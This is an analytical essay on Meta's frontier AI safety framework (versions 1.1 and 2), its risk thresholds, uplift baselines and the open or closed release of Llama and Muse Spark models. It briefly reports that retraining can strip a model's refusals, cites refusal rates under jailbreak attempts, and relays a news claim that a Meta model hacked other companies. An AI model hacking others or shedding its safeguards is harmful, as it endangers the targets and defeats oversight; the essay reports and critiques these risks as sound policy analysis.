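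Meta then tested whether a model had the abilities a threat scenario requires, and gave the model one of three risk levels. A model was a critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. It was a high risk if it gave attackers "significant uplift" without enabling the whole scenario. Any other model was a moderate risk, and Meta could release it.

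In an appendix, Meta wrote that a model reaches the critical level if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta might run an uplift study to separate high risk from moderate, which it defined as a comparison with people who have only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". In its trials of Llama 3, Meta had given the control group only the internet, an easier baseline for a new model to beat.

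Meta set no numerical cut-off for "significant" uplift. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to set one, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers.

### The reference class

Meta also compared a model with others before testing it. While planning a model, staff estimated its capabilities, uses, the kinds of input it would handle and the computing power it would need, and looked for similar models inside and outside the company. Meta called these the "reference class" and used them to check whether development was going as expected and to choose which tests to run. If Meta expected a model to go well beyond the current frontier, it would hold an exercise in advance to work out whether the model could cause new kinds of disaster.

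Comparing a new model with those already in use is a reasonable way to decide what to examine most closely, since a similar model is less likely to pose unexpected risks. The comparison is less useful for deciding how much protection a model needs, because Meta chose safeguards partly based on those that developers had applied to other models in the same class. If those safeguards are poor, matching them achieves little.

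Meta was also inconsistent about which models version 1.1 covered. The scope section included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the definitions included only those that "exceed" them. Under the second wording, Meta could release a model that only matched the best rival without applying the framework.

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on 5 April 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card*. Meta's model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, named weapons, child safety and help with cyberattacks as three critical risk areas. Meta does not appear to have published a rating of moderate, high or critical for either model under version 1.1.

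### Objections to "uniquely"

Three days after Meta adopted the framework, the Center for AI Policy asked whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. Meta answers the first question in its appendix. If another model could enable the attack, it could happen anyway, so Meta does not consider the new model a critical risk.

Whether a model counts as unique when experts could provide the same help depends on the attacker. In one of Meta's scenarios, a small group with low or moderate skill becomes able to do complex laboratory work. Experts elsewhere don't help the group unless they join it, so a model that replaced an expert could still be unique for it. Meta could have avoided the confusion by specifying the attacker in its definition.

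*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed to a similar loophole in how Meta measured uplift. Because Meta compared a model with existing AI models, it could deploy a dangerous one if something already available was "similarly dangerous". This is the more serious objection for open releases, since a high rating, short of critical, was enough for Meta to withhold a model.

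The Center also objected that a model had to have "all" of the abilities a scenario requires, so one that helped with only a single important step would not qualify. That is a fair criticism of the critical level. But a model that greatly improved a single key step could still count as high risk, and Meta would then not release it unless safeguards reduced the risk.

Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund some of the laboratory trials. The Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains the thinking behind tests like Meta's. It argues that looking only at capabilities may miss how people would use a system after its release. Testing for outcomes recognizes that the same ability can do good or harm. For example, a model with expert knowledge of viruses could help design vaccines, so the knowledge alone is a poor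 reason to withhold the model. This is a good argument for starting from outcomes, but not for requiring that a model be the only way to reach them, which is the requirement critics disliked.

### The line between high and critical risk

A commenter on the *Meta Frontier AI Framework* post was "very happy" to see the document and thought it a stronger commitment than expected, but suspected that the line between high and critical risk was "a distinction without a difference". The problem is the combination of "uniquely enable" and "net new". An outcome is net new if attackers cannot yet bring it about at a particular cost, so a model that makes an attack cheaper uniquely enables it for someone who could not afford it before. The commenter's example was biological weapons, which attackers have already made, as the anthrax attacks showed. Any saving of time or money would then count as a critical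 risk, and no risks would be left at the high level.

Meta could preserve the distinction between giving uplift and enabling a threat scenario by fixing the attacker's budget in advance. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack now costs $100,000 and the scenario is an attack for under $50,000. A model that cuts the cost to $70,000 gives uplift but does not enable the scenario, while a model that cuts it to $40,000 enables it. But in its cyber scenarios Meta wrote only "significantly less" than the black-market price, without a figure, so nobody outside the company can tell how low the cost must be to meet the threshold.

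In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum supported levels that rise in proportion to how useful a model is for bringing about the outcome. This is a sensible reason to have several levels, but it makes the difference between high and critical a matter of degree. Meta had drawn the line between helping with a scenario and making it possible.

Meta could also lower a critical rating. If a model appeared to enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. It might find that an attacker could now do the laboratory work but still could not obtain the materials. Meta would then add a scenario about obtaining materials and test the model again, and the model could drop to high risk. This is a reasonable check, because an attacker who can complete one step may still be unable to cause the catastrophe. The check alone would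 not have justified publishing the weights, since attackers might later overcome the remaining barrier, but Meta did not release high-risk models until it had reduced the risk to moderate.

### The revision of April 2026

Meta adopted version 2 of the framework on 7 April 2026 and announced it the next day, alongside a safety report on its new Muse Spark model. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said it applied to open models, closed models and models available through an API. Version 2 also added loss of control as an area of risk, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

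These are the clauses that bear most on marginal risk:

| Clause | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that "match or exceed" the frontier (scope section), or only those that "exceed" it (definitions) | Those likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or at least equal to one that Meta has already found could contribute to a catastrophe; also any trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations |
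| Critical risk | Would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Measure for critical risk | Stop development | Develop and deploy only with validated safeguards |
| High risk | Gives "significant uplift" but does not enable a scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
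| Measure for high risk | Do not release | Deploy only with validated safeguards |
| "Net new" | Not achievable with "existing tools and resources" | Not achievable with those tools "but without access to general-purpose AI" |
| Cost baseline for cyber scenarios | Black-market prices | What is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities" |
| Control group in an uplift study | Existing resources, including AI models | The same |

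Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines "substantially contribute" as being "a material factor in a given outcome". A model can be a material factor even if attackers had an alternative, just as a getaway driver contributes to a bank robbery even if the robbers could easily have hired someone else. On this reading, Meta can no longer justify releasing a model merely because another model would have served attackers equally well.

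In the change log, Meta wrote that the new phrase replaced "uniquely enable" at both the high and critical levels. But the test that mattered for high risk in version 1.1 was "significant uplift". The bigger change for release decisions may therefore be that Meta no longer defines the high level by comparison with what attackers could do before.

The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one branch of the critical level, but Meta loosened its definition. Meta still describes such a model as "an essential controlling factor" but dropped the sentence about a scenario that would not occur without it. It did not mention this in the change log. The change makes it less clear whether a model would still count as unique if a rival were equally capable.

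### Safeguards instead of stopping

For high-risk models, the change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is less permissive in practice than it looks. Under version 1.1, Meta was already supposed to reduce the risk to moderate, after which it could release the model. Under version 2, it must show that its safeguards have reduced the risk to that level.

The change is greater at the critical level. Version 1.1 required Meta to pause development while it investigated, and not to resume until it had adequate safeguards. Under version 2, Meta normally continues development, provided that the safeguards work and the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but the document gives no figure for an acceptable level. Collman, Rogero and Brewer had already complained in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that none of the five companies they reviewed,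 including Meta, provided for estimating the probability of the risks.

Collman and colleagues also complained that companies treated test results as if they showed everything a model could do. A test shows what the testers managed to get out of the model, and later users may get more. Meta partly addressed this in version 2. Before releasing a model's weights, it must train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get from it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

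Meta also has to test safeguards against the attackers each kind of release would allow. For open weights, these include people who can retrain the model. One example in version 2 is BioTIER, a test on which a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical attempts to get round its refusals. A hosted model might pass when a retrained copy would fail, so Meta could find the same model safe enough to offer through an interface but too dangerous to publish. It will have to apply this distinction to open releases such as Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it planned to publish, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

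### The baselines that Meta changed without listing them

Meta made two other important edits that it did not list in the change log or mention in its announcement. Both remove at least some AI models from the baseline.

The first change concerns "net new". The "existing tools and resources" of version 1.1 would naturally include AI models already on the market. As those models improved, more disasters would become possible with existing tools, and fewer would count as net new. A rival could remove an outcome from Meta's list by publishing a model that made it possible. Meta prevented this by adding the words "but without access to general-purpose AI". An outcome that attackers can bring about only with AI now counts as new, even if many AI models can already help with it.

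The second edit replaced black-market prices as the baseline in the cyber scenarios. In version 2, Meta compares the cost and time of an attack with what is feasible in the "ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities". Investigators can look up a black-market price, but it falls if criminals use AI to work more cheaply. Each new model would then be compared with a price that earlier models had already lowered. The new baseline should be steadier, but it is harder to observe, because analysts have to estimate what attacks would cost without the models that attackers are using.

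The wording of the second edit is imprecise. Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a model that Meta is developing for deployment, so a literal reading of the baseline would exclude only Meta's own models and keep everyone else's. Meta probably didn't mean this, given its edit to "net new", but it could have removed the doubt by using "general-purpose AI" in both places.

Meta also changed the attack scenarios. In version 1.1, the first cyber scenario was an attack on a fully updated company network with the best available protection, carried out by AI from start to finish. The LessWrong post described Meta's cyber thresholds as "very high". In version 2, the target need only have the protection typical of its kind, and the model need only contribute substantially to the attack, so a less capable model could meet the threshold. But the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant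 financial loss.

Meta labelled its list "key changes", so it did not claim the list was complete. It also had little obvious reason to hide the removal of AI from the baseline, since that makes the rules stricter. Still, anyone who relied on the change log would know that the main test had changed but not what Meta now compared a model with. Without an explanation, it is hard to tell whether Meta had given up the old comparison on principle or was only tidying the wording.

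### Where other models still count

The new cyber tests mostly measure what a model can do, without subtracting what other models can do. Meta starts with simple hacking exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, counting an exercise as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, Meta moves on to harder tests. For a model with the same chance $p$ of succeeding on every attempt:

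$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.13$$

A model with only about a 13% chance of success on each attempt can reach the first threshold. Meta then treats it as a provisional high risk and does not deploy it in that form until it has finished the harder tests. The rating stays high only if the model reliably succeeds at something much more difficult, such as breaking into a realistic company network without setting off an alarm, or exploiting a critical flaw in widely used software. Whether a rival's model can do the same does not affect the result.

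Meta was less clear about chemical and biological weapons. It wrote that, where possible, it would compare a model's performance with a level high enough to remove an attacker's existing difficulties, such as a human expert's. This comparison also does not depend on other models. But in the introduction to version 2, Meta still defined its thresholds for weapons by "the level of uplift", and still defined an uplift study as one in which the control group may use existing AI models. If those models are already very helpful, the study could find no uplift even from a model that performs as well as an expert.

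Meta also keeps the reference class, but now promises to test the comparable models and include the results in its public reports. Outsiders can then see how a new model compares with the alternatives, instead of taking Meta's word that equally capable models exist.

### One model under both versions

Suppose, using invented figures, that breaking into a well-protected company costs a criminal group $100,000 without AI and $10,000 with the best open model, which a rival of Meta has published. The damage would be large enough to count as catastrophic. Meta now has an equally good model, so the attack would also cost $10,000 with Meta's model. Criminals already use the rival's model, and the black-market price of such an attack has fallen to $12,000.

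Under the definitions in version 1.1, Meta's model may not count as frontier AI, since it only equals the best model. If Meta follows the scope section instead and applies the framework, the model still passes. The outcome is not net new, because attackers can already achieve it with an existing tool. A cost of $10,000 is not significantly less than the black-market price. The attack could happen without Meta's model, so the model does not uniquely enable it. In an uplift study, a control group using the rival's model would do just as well. Meta can therefore rate its model moderate and publish the weights. If the rival followed the same rules, it could use Meta's model to justify releasing its own.

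Version 2 covers the model if it is better at hacking than Meta's earlier ones, or if Meta used enough computing power to train it. The existence of the rival's model no longer removes the outcome from the list, and on the natural reading Meta must compare the attack with its cost without frontier AI. The saving from Meta's model is therefore very different under the two baselines:

$$\frac{\text{cost with the rival's model}}{\text{cost with Meta's model}} = \frac{\$10{,}000}{\$10{,}000} = 1 \qquad \frac{\text{cost without frontier AI}}{\text{cost with Meta's model}} = \frac{\$100{,}000}{\$10{,}000} = 10$$

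If the model also passes Meta's harder hacking tests, it counts as high risk. Meta could deploy it through an interface if its safeguards worked there, but it could publish the weights only if the safeguards also held up against people who retrain the model. Under version 1.1, the same model could have gone straight to open release.

Under version 1.1, Meta could have reached the same answer even if the rival's model had been closed. Meta defined an uplift study without regard to whether the existing AI models were open or whether their developers could block an attacker. It could therefore have used a monitored model as the baseline for an unmonitored one. Version 2 closes this loophole in its cyber tests, where Meta's model is judged on its own results.

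The result might differ in a biological example. Suppose novices using Meta's model can plan a biological attack as well as an expert, but so can novices using a rival's model. Meta's model looks like a high risk when its users are compared with an expert, but it adds no risk when they are compared with a control group that has the rival's model. Meta did not specify in version 2 which result should prevail, and it could publish the weights if it based its decision on the uplift study.

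## How did Meta's release decisions change as its models neared the frontier?

Meta published the weights of its leading language models until 2025, then kept its next one, Muse Spark, closed in April 2026. In October 2026 it published the weights of a later Muse Spark version, when it already had a more advanced model. By 2026 Zuckerberg was publicly defending open release mainly as protection against concentrated power and as a way to compete with China, with less emphasis than before on how little open release helps attackers.

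### Zuckerberg's condition for closing a model

In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta might one day stop opening its models. He said this could happen if AI's capabilities changed significantly, because it might then not be safe to open-source a model, according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025).

This condition is about total risk, but in his open letter three months later Zuckerberg compared models with web search. The two tests can give different answers once several companies have dangerous models.

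On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI systems had begun to improve themselves slowly and that superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) was in sight. He expected it to raise "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not explain which dangers an open release would increase, or compare Meta's models with anyone else's.

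By then, *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, judged that Meta was falling behind the leading developers. It called the loss of Meta's lead in open models to DeepSeek the "real wake-up call". DeepSeek's lead should have made Meta's marginal-risk argument easier to defend, since attackers could already download something better than Llama. Zuckerberg was becoming more cautious just as the marginal risk of publishing Meta's existing models was falling, though his warning was about more powerful future models.

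### The closed release of Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta had set up the year before. People could use the model on Meta's website and in its app, and selected users could preview the API, but nobody outside the company could download the weights. The Decoder called this a "sharp break" from Meta's earlier practice.

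Meta does not seem to have given a reason at the time for keeping the weights closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, did say there were "plans to open-source future versions", and Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Journalists suggested commercial reasons. The Decoder wrote that Meta's enormous spending on computing and staff would have to start paying for itself. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* later described the new models as ones Meta could keep to itself and charge people to use. Muse Spark was also not clearly the best model available. An unnamed Meta executive admitted that it did not yet match ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in every area, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Capital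 Brief.

### A high rating despite a similar open model

Meta published its test results in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April. Meta rated the model a high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one of its threat scenarios. Substantial contribution to a threat scenario was the main test in version 2 of Meta's release rules, adopted that month.

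Part of the evidence was Muse Spark's large improvement over Llama. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, compared with 26.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released openly a year earlier. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, scored 41.6%.

Meta also built 44 tasks around the obstacles that usually stop people from carrying out chemical or biological attacks, such as making the agent or avoiding detection. Specialists wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta counted an answer as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points, and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%. The material was too sensitive to send to other companies' servers, so Meta compared Muse Spark only with three open models it could run itself. Meta did not name them, but described one, labeled model A, as close to the best open model then available.

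The table shows how many tasks each model completed well enough to count as at least possibly enabling. Meta left out tasks that model C refused.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

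In total, Muse Spark met the threshold on 30 tasks and model A on 29. Under Meta's 2024 reasoning, this would have been a good argument for publishing Muse Spark, since attackers could already download a model that helped about as much. Meta still gave Muse Spark a high rating because it based the rating on what Muse Spark could do and treated the comparison as background.

The near-tie can hide real differences between the models, because an answer worth 49% of the points counts as a failure and one worth 50% counts as a success. Model A also graded every answer, including its own. Meta gave the models no tools or internet access and therefore called the scores a lower bound. Specialists disagreed about how good an answer must be to help a real attacker. Because Meta withheld the names of the open models, outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

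### Safeguards that only work on Meta's servers

After adding safeguards, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model in its own products. The main safeguard was refusing dangerous requests. On BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, Meta's assistant refused 98%, compared with about 21% for Kimi K2.5 and 13% for DeepSeek R1. Meta also set up systems to deter people who kept trying to misuse the model and to look for worrying patterns in a user's activity over time.

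Meta did not test how well the refusals would survive retraining, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. The lower rating therefore applied only to the hosted model. Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts create new kinds of biological weapons, because users could not yet connect the model to their own tools through a public API. Anyone with the weights could connect the model to their own tools. Meta promised more reports if it released versions with different risks.

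In July Meta opened an API to outside developers with an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1. According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg said the aim was to offer strong models "at very low cost". The update was much better at hacking. Its first-attempt success rate on Cybench, a set of security exercises, was 92.9%, up from 65.4% for the April model.

In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta kept the high rating for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity. Muse Spark 1.1 still succeeded only 0.5% of the time on realistic attacks with many steps, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta could have argued that criminals would do better with GPT-5.5, but again it did not use a rival's stronger model to justify a lower rating. It brought the risk back to moderate with safeguards designed for the API.

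### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026, a month after that report, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, its first open model in more than a year. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

Glimmer was the easier release to justify. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer with one graphics card. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta reported that Glimmer beat two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, on half of about two dozen tests. If Glimmer is only about as good as models people can already download, withholding it would achieve little.

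Meta trained Glimmer partly on text generated by its larger closed models, a method called distillation. Distillation can pass some of a closed model's abilities to an open one, perhaps including harmful ones, so developers need to test the smaller model separately. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg defended distillation in general, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe.

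Muse Spark 1.2 was a harder case for open release. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) described it as Meta's most advanced model on the market, and Meta had judged its predecessor safe partly because users accessed it through an API.

### From attackers to concentrated power

In his August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that the greatest danger was a single company or government gaining too much control over AI. He told Axios in an interview (*Zuckerberg*) that he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discussed. In a piece covered by the Washington Examiner (*Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*), he called the balance of power "the foundation of safety".

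Concentration was not a new theme. He had warned in his July 2024 letter against leaving power with a few companies, alongside his comparison of models with web search. But in the parts of the 2026 essay that the press quoted, he did not compare what attackers could do with and without Meta's model. The argument he made there runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give great power to whoever controls it.
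2. If only a few institutions have it, they can dominate everyone else.
3. If many people have it, they can keep one another in check.
4. American developers should therefore publish strong open models, or people will use Chinese ones.

This argument can justify a release even if the marginal risk is large. Someone who accepts it might agree that publishing a model would lead to more cyber attacks, but still support publishing it to avoid domination by one company or state. The two dangers are hard to compare because researchers can at least test how much a model helps an attacker, while nobody has a comparable measure of how much one release spreads power.

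How much power a release spreads also matters. People who wanted a capable open model could already download a Chinese one, so a new Meta model would give them an American option but would not end a monopoly. Companies that kept their models closed would still have the strongest ones.

Critics objected to other steps in the argument. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked how Meta thought anyone could control systems far more capable than people. If nobody can control such a system, giving it to more people does not create a balance of power. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted that a Meta model was among those that had recently hacked other companies. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, supported open models but thought only Meta would gain if everyone depended on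 its systems.

Zuckerberg also warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead over foreign developers. This warning is in tension with Meta's earlier reasoning, because if a month matters so much in competition between countries, it may also matter to defenders repairing their software. A month could matter more in one case than in the other, but Zuckerberg would need to explain why.

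His case for competing with China differs from his 2024 warning about espionage. He opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted American ones to be the best in the world. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported in October that Wang expected Chinese developers to use Meta's open model and welcomed the prospect. Meta wants people everywhere, including in China, to build on American technology.

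### Who approves a release

Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. For Muse Spark in April, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, both Meta employees, had been responsible for the key decisions on risk.

This could be an improvement, because the people who build a model have an interest in releasing it. Its value depends partly on whether the directors can block a release, whether they have their own technical advisers, and whether the public will see their criteria. Zuckerberg has long held a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so directors who displeased him could lose their seats.

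Their review would matter more for open models than for closed ones. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the Trump administration would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests (*Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### Muse Spark 1.2 becomes Muse Spark Open

Meta published the promised weights on 15 October 2026, about nine weeks after the essay, and called the model Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the open version of Muse Spark 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

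In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta acknowledged that open weights raise their own safety questions and said it had therefore given the model extra safety training. It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model met the thresholds for release under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta had used a different name for its rules in April. It referred readers to a model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be available soon.

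Meta therefore took the irreversible step before the full report appeared. A late report had mattered less in April for Muse Spark, a closed model that Meta could still have withdrawn.

The announcement also does not fully explain why Meta considered an open release acceptable. Meta had twice rated earlier versions a high risk before safeguards, and had lowered the rating partly by monitoring users, which it cannot do with an open model. Meta may have found that the extra training survives attempts to remove it, which would be an important technical result, or that Muse Spark 1.2 was less dangerous than it had feared. Or it may have decided that the model added little to what Chinese open models already offered. The announcement does not give the rating before safeguards, describe any test in which someone retrained the model to cause harm, or compare its risks with those of other open models.

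Under version 2, Meta had to test how an open model would hold up against people able to retrain it. Meta recommended software that made retraining easy for legitimate users, and anyone can use the same software to try to remove the model's refusals. Without the results of this testing, "met the thresholds" is hard to interpret.

Meta could reasonably argue that if Chinese open models were already as good as Muse Spark Open, an attacker gained little from its release. Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open model, whereas in July 2024 it had called Llama 3.1 405B the first open model at the frontier. To support this argument, Meta needed to compare retrained versions of Muse Spark Open and the best Chinese models on dangerous tasks. Its April tests of Muse Spark and three open models were a start, but they covered an earlier version and did not include retraining.

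### Safety, money and performance

By October, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without saying whether it would publish the weights. Meta had also launched a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, which it intended to keep closed. According to the TechCentral.ie report, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. It is not clear whether "security" meant preventing misuse, protecting the weights from rivals, or both.

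Meta's practice of keeping its newest model closed while publishing an older one is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's warning about concentration. If the main danger is that only a few companies have the most powerful AI, Meta adds to it by keeping Muse Wonder closed. Publishing an older model helps, but Meta keeps an advantage over everyone who uses that model. The practice fits better with a concern about misuse, because a delay gives Meta time to see how people abuse a hosted model before it releases the weights. It also fits an ordinary business plan of charging for the newest model and giving away older ones.

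The high biological rating supports a safety explanation for the closure in April. Meta had found a large increase in ability since Llama 4, the kind of change that Zuckerberg had said might make open release unsafe. But Meta promised open versions on the day it launched the closed one, before it could have known how dangerous the open versions would be. Meta also assumed closed weights in its safety report, rather than testing an open release and rejecting it.

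The evidence for a commercial motive is stronger. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue". That became less true once Meta started offering its own models to developers through an API. Weak performance explains why Meta rebuilt its AI programme better than it explains the closure, because a company whose model trails its rivals' has less to lose by publishing it.

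When Meta returned to openness, it did not report that the danger had fallen between versions 1.1 and 1.2. Safety concerns seem to have affected how Meta released the model, through the extra training, more than whether it released the model at all. Nolan suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum and reassure investors after disappointing models, and that openness gave it a political argument for public and government support. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presented the change as a new attempt to rescue a struggling strategy.

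The licence also suggests a commercial motive. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reported that companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Meta before they can sell access to the model. This requirement protects Meta's API business from large competitors but does not stop an attacker from running a private copy. Lighter regulation is a less likely motive, because the European Union's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those that pose systemic risks.

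Meta's decision on whether to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 could provide better evidence. If Meta publishes them as soon as newer models make that version commercially unimportant, the business explanation will look stronger. If it keeps an outdated model closed and publishes tests showing why, that would be good evidence that safety can override its reasons for openness.

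## Is the reasoning circular?

Critics of marginal-risk reasoning make two similar complaints. The first is that a developer can publish a model, count it among the tools attackers already have, and then judge its next model against that larger set of tools. The second is that several developers can each point to the others' models, so no developer counts as the cause of any harm. Neither kind of reasoning is strictly circular, but both allow the total risk to grow while every release passes the marginal-risk test.

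### A developer's own models in the baseline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker succeeds 1.0% of the time with today's tools. A developer allows no release to raise this rate by more than 0.2 percentage points. It then publishes ten models, each of which adds 0.1 points.

| Release | Success rate afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
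| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |

Each release adds only half of what the rule allows, but together they double the success rate. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 now succeed instead of 10. If the developer had measured from the start, it would have stopped after the second release. Writing $r_n$ for the success rate after release $n$:

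$$r_{10} - r_0 = \sum_{n=1}^{10} (r_n - r_{n-1}) = 10 \times 0.1 = 1.0$$

The rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps.

The problem gets worse if the developer states each increase as a percentage of the current rate. The first release raises the rate by 10% and the last by only about 5%, though both add the same number of successful attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises stating increases in absolute terms for a similar reason: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

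The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* also points out that a company could progress at the same pace but release more often, so that each model adds less risk. In its example, one model that added 0.5 points would break the rule, while five models that added 0.1 points each would pass. Smaller steps do give the developer more chances to notice trouble and stop, but it can't take back the open models it has already published.

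Small increases are also very hard to measure. An uplift study would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1.0% to 1.1% at the usual level of significance. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 2.0% would take about 2,300 in each group. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. A developer that compares each new model with the last one could therefore find "no significant uplift" ten times in a row without noticing that the success rate had doubled.

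Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) apply this complaint to open releases in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that comparing a new model with others on the market can be useful, but argue that it should not be the only comparison, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. They describe judging an open release against the previous one as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

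Others describe the same danger for AI developers in general. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep".

None of these warnings is specifically about Meta, but its February 2025 rules allowed for the same problem. The existing tools in the "net new" criterion could include earlier Llama models, and Meta wrote that it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. Successive Llama models could therefore each have made an attack slightly easier, without any one of them enabling it, until the attack was possible with existing tools and Meta could remove it from the list. Meta may not have intended this, since it mentioned removing outcomes in connection with a better understanding of AI.

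The charge of circularity fits Meta's rules better than its known decisions. In its trials of Llama 3, Meta gave the control groups internet access but no earlier Llama model. In April 2026, Meta rated Muse Spark a high risk even though an open model had done almost as well on Meta's tests, and its new rules excluded general-purpose AI from the "net new" comparison.

An argument is circular if it assumes what it sets out to prove. The developer in the example defends its tenth release by citing the availability of its ninth model, not by assuming that the tenth is safe. The chain of comparisons also has a beginning, because the developer had to compare its first model with tools that included none of its own. The reasoning is therefore not circular, but the baseline moves with each release, and the developer is wrong to treat its earlier releases as outside circumstances when it chose to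 make them. The reasoning would be closer to circular if a developer argued that a capability would soon be public anyway because it planned to publish another such model itself.

### Developers who cite each other

Suppose two companies, A and B, publish equally capable models on the same day. An attacker succeeds 1.0% of the time with neither model and 2.0% with either one, and having both is no better than having one. Then:

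$$\begin{aligned}
\text{added by A, given B} &= 2.0 - 2.0 = 0 \\
\text{added by B, given A} &= 2.0 - 2.0 = 0 \\
\text{added by both together} &= 2.0 - 1.0 = 1.0
\end{aligned}$$

Meta's 2025 "uniquely enable" test was whether a threat scenario would still occur without a particular model. If either A or B alone had withheld its model, attackers would have used the other's. Both models therefore pass, and by this standard neither company is responsible for the ten extra successes in every 1,000 attempts. The test fails here because it removes only one model at a time, so it misses any harm that either model could have caused alone.

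The result also depends on timing. If B had published a week after A, then under the test A would have been responsible for the whole increase and B for none of it, although B's model was just as dangerous.

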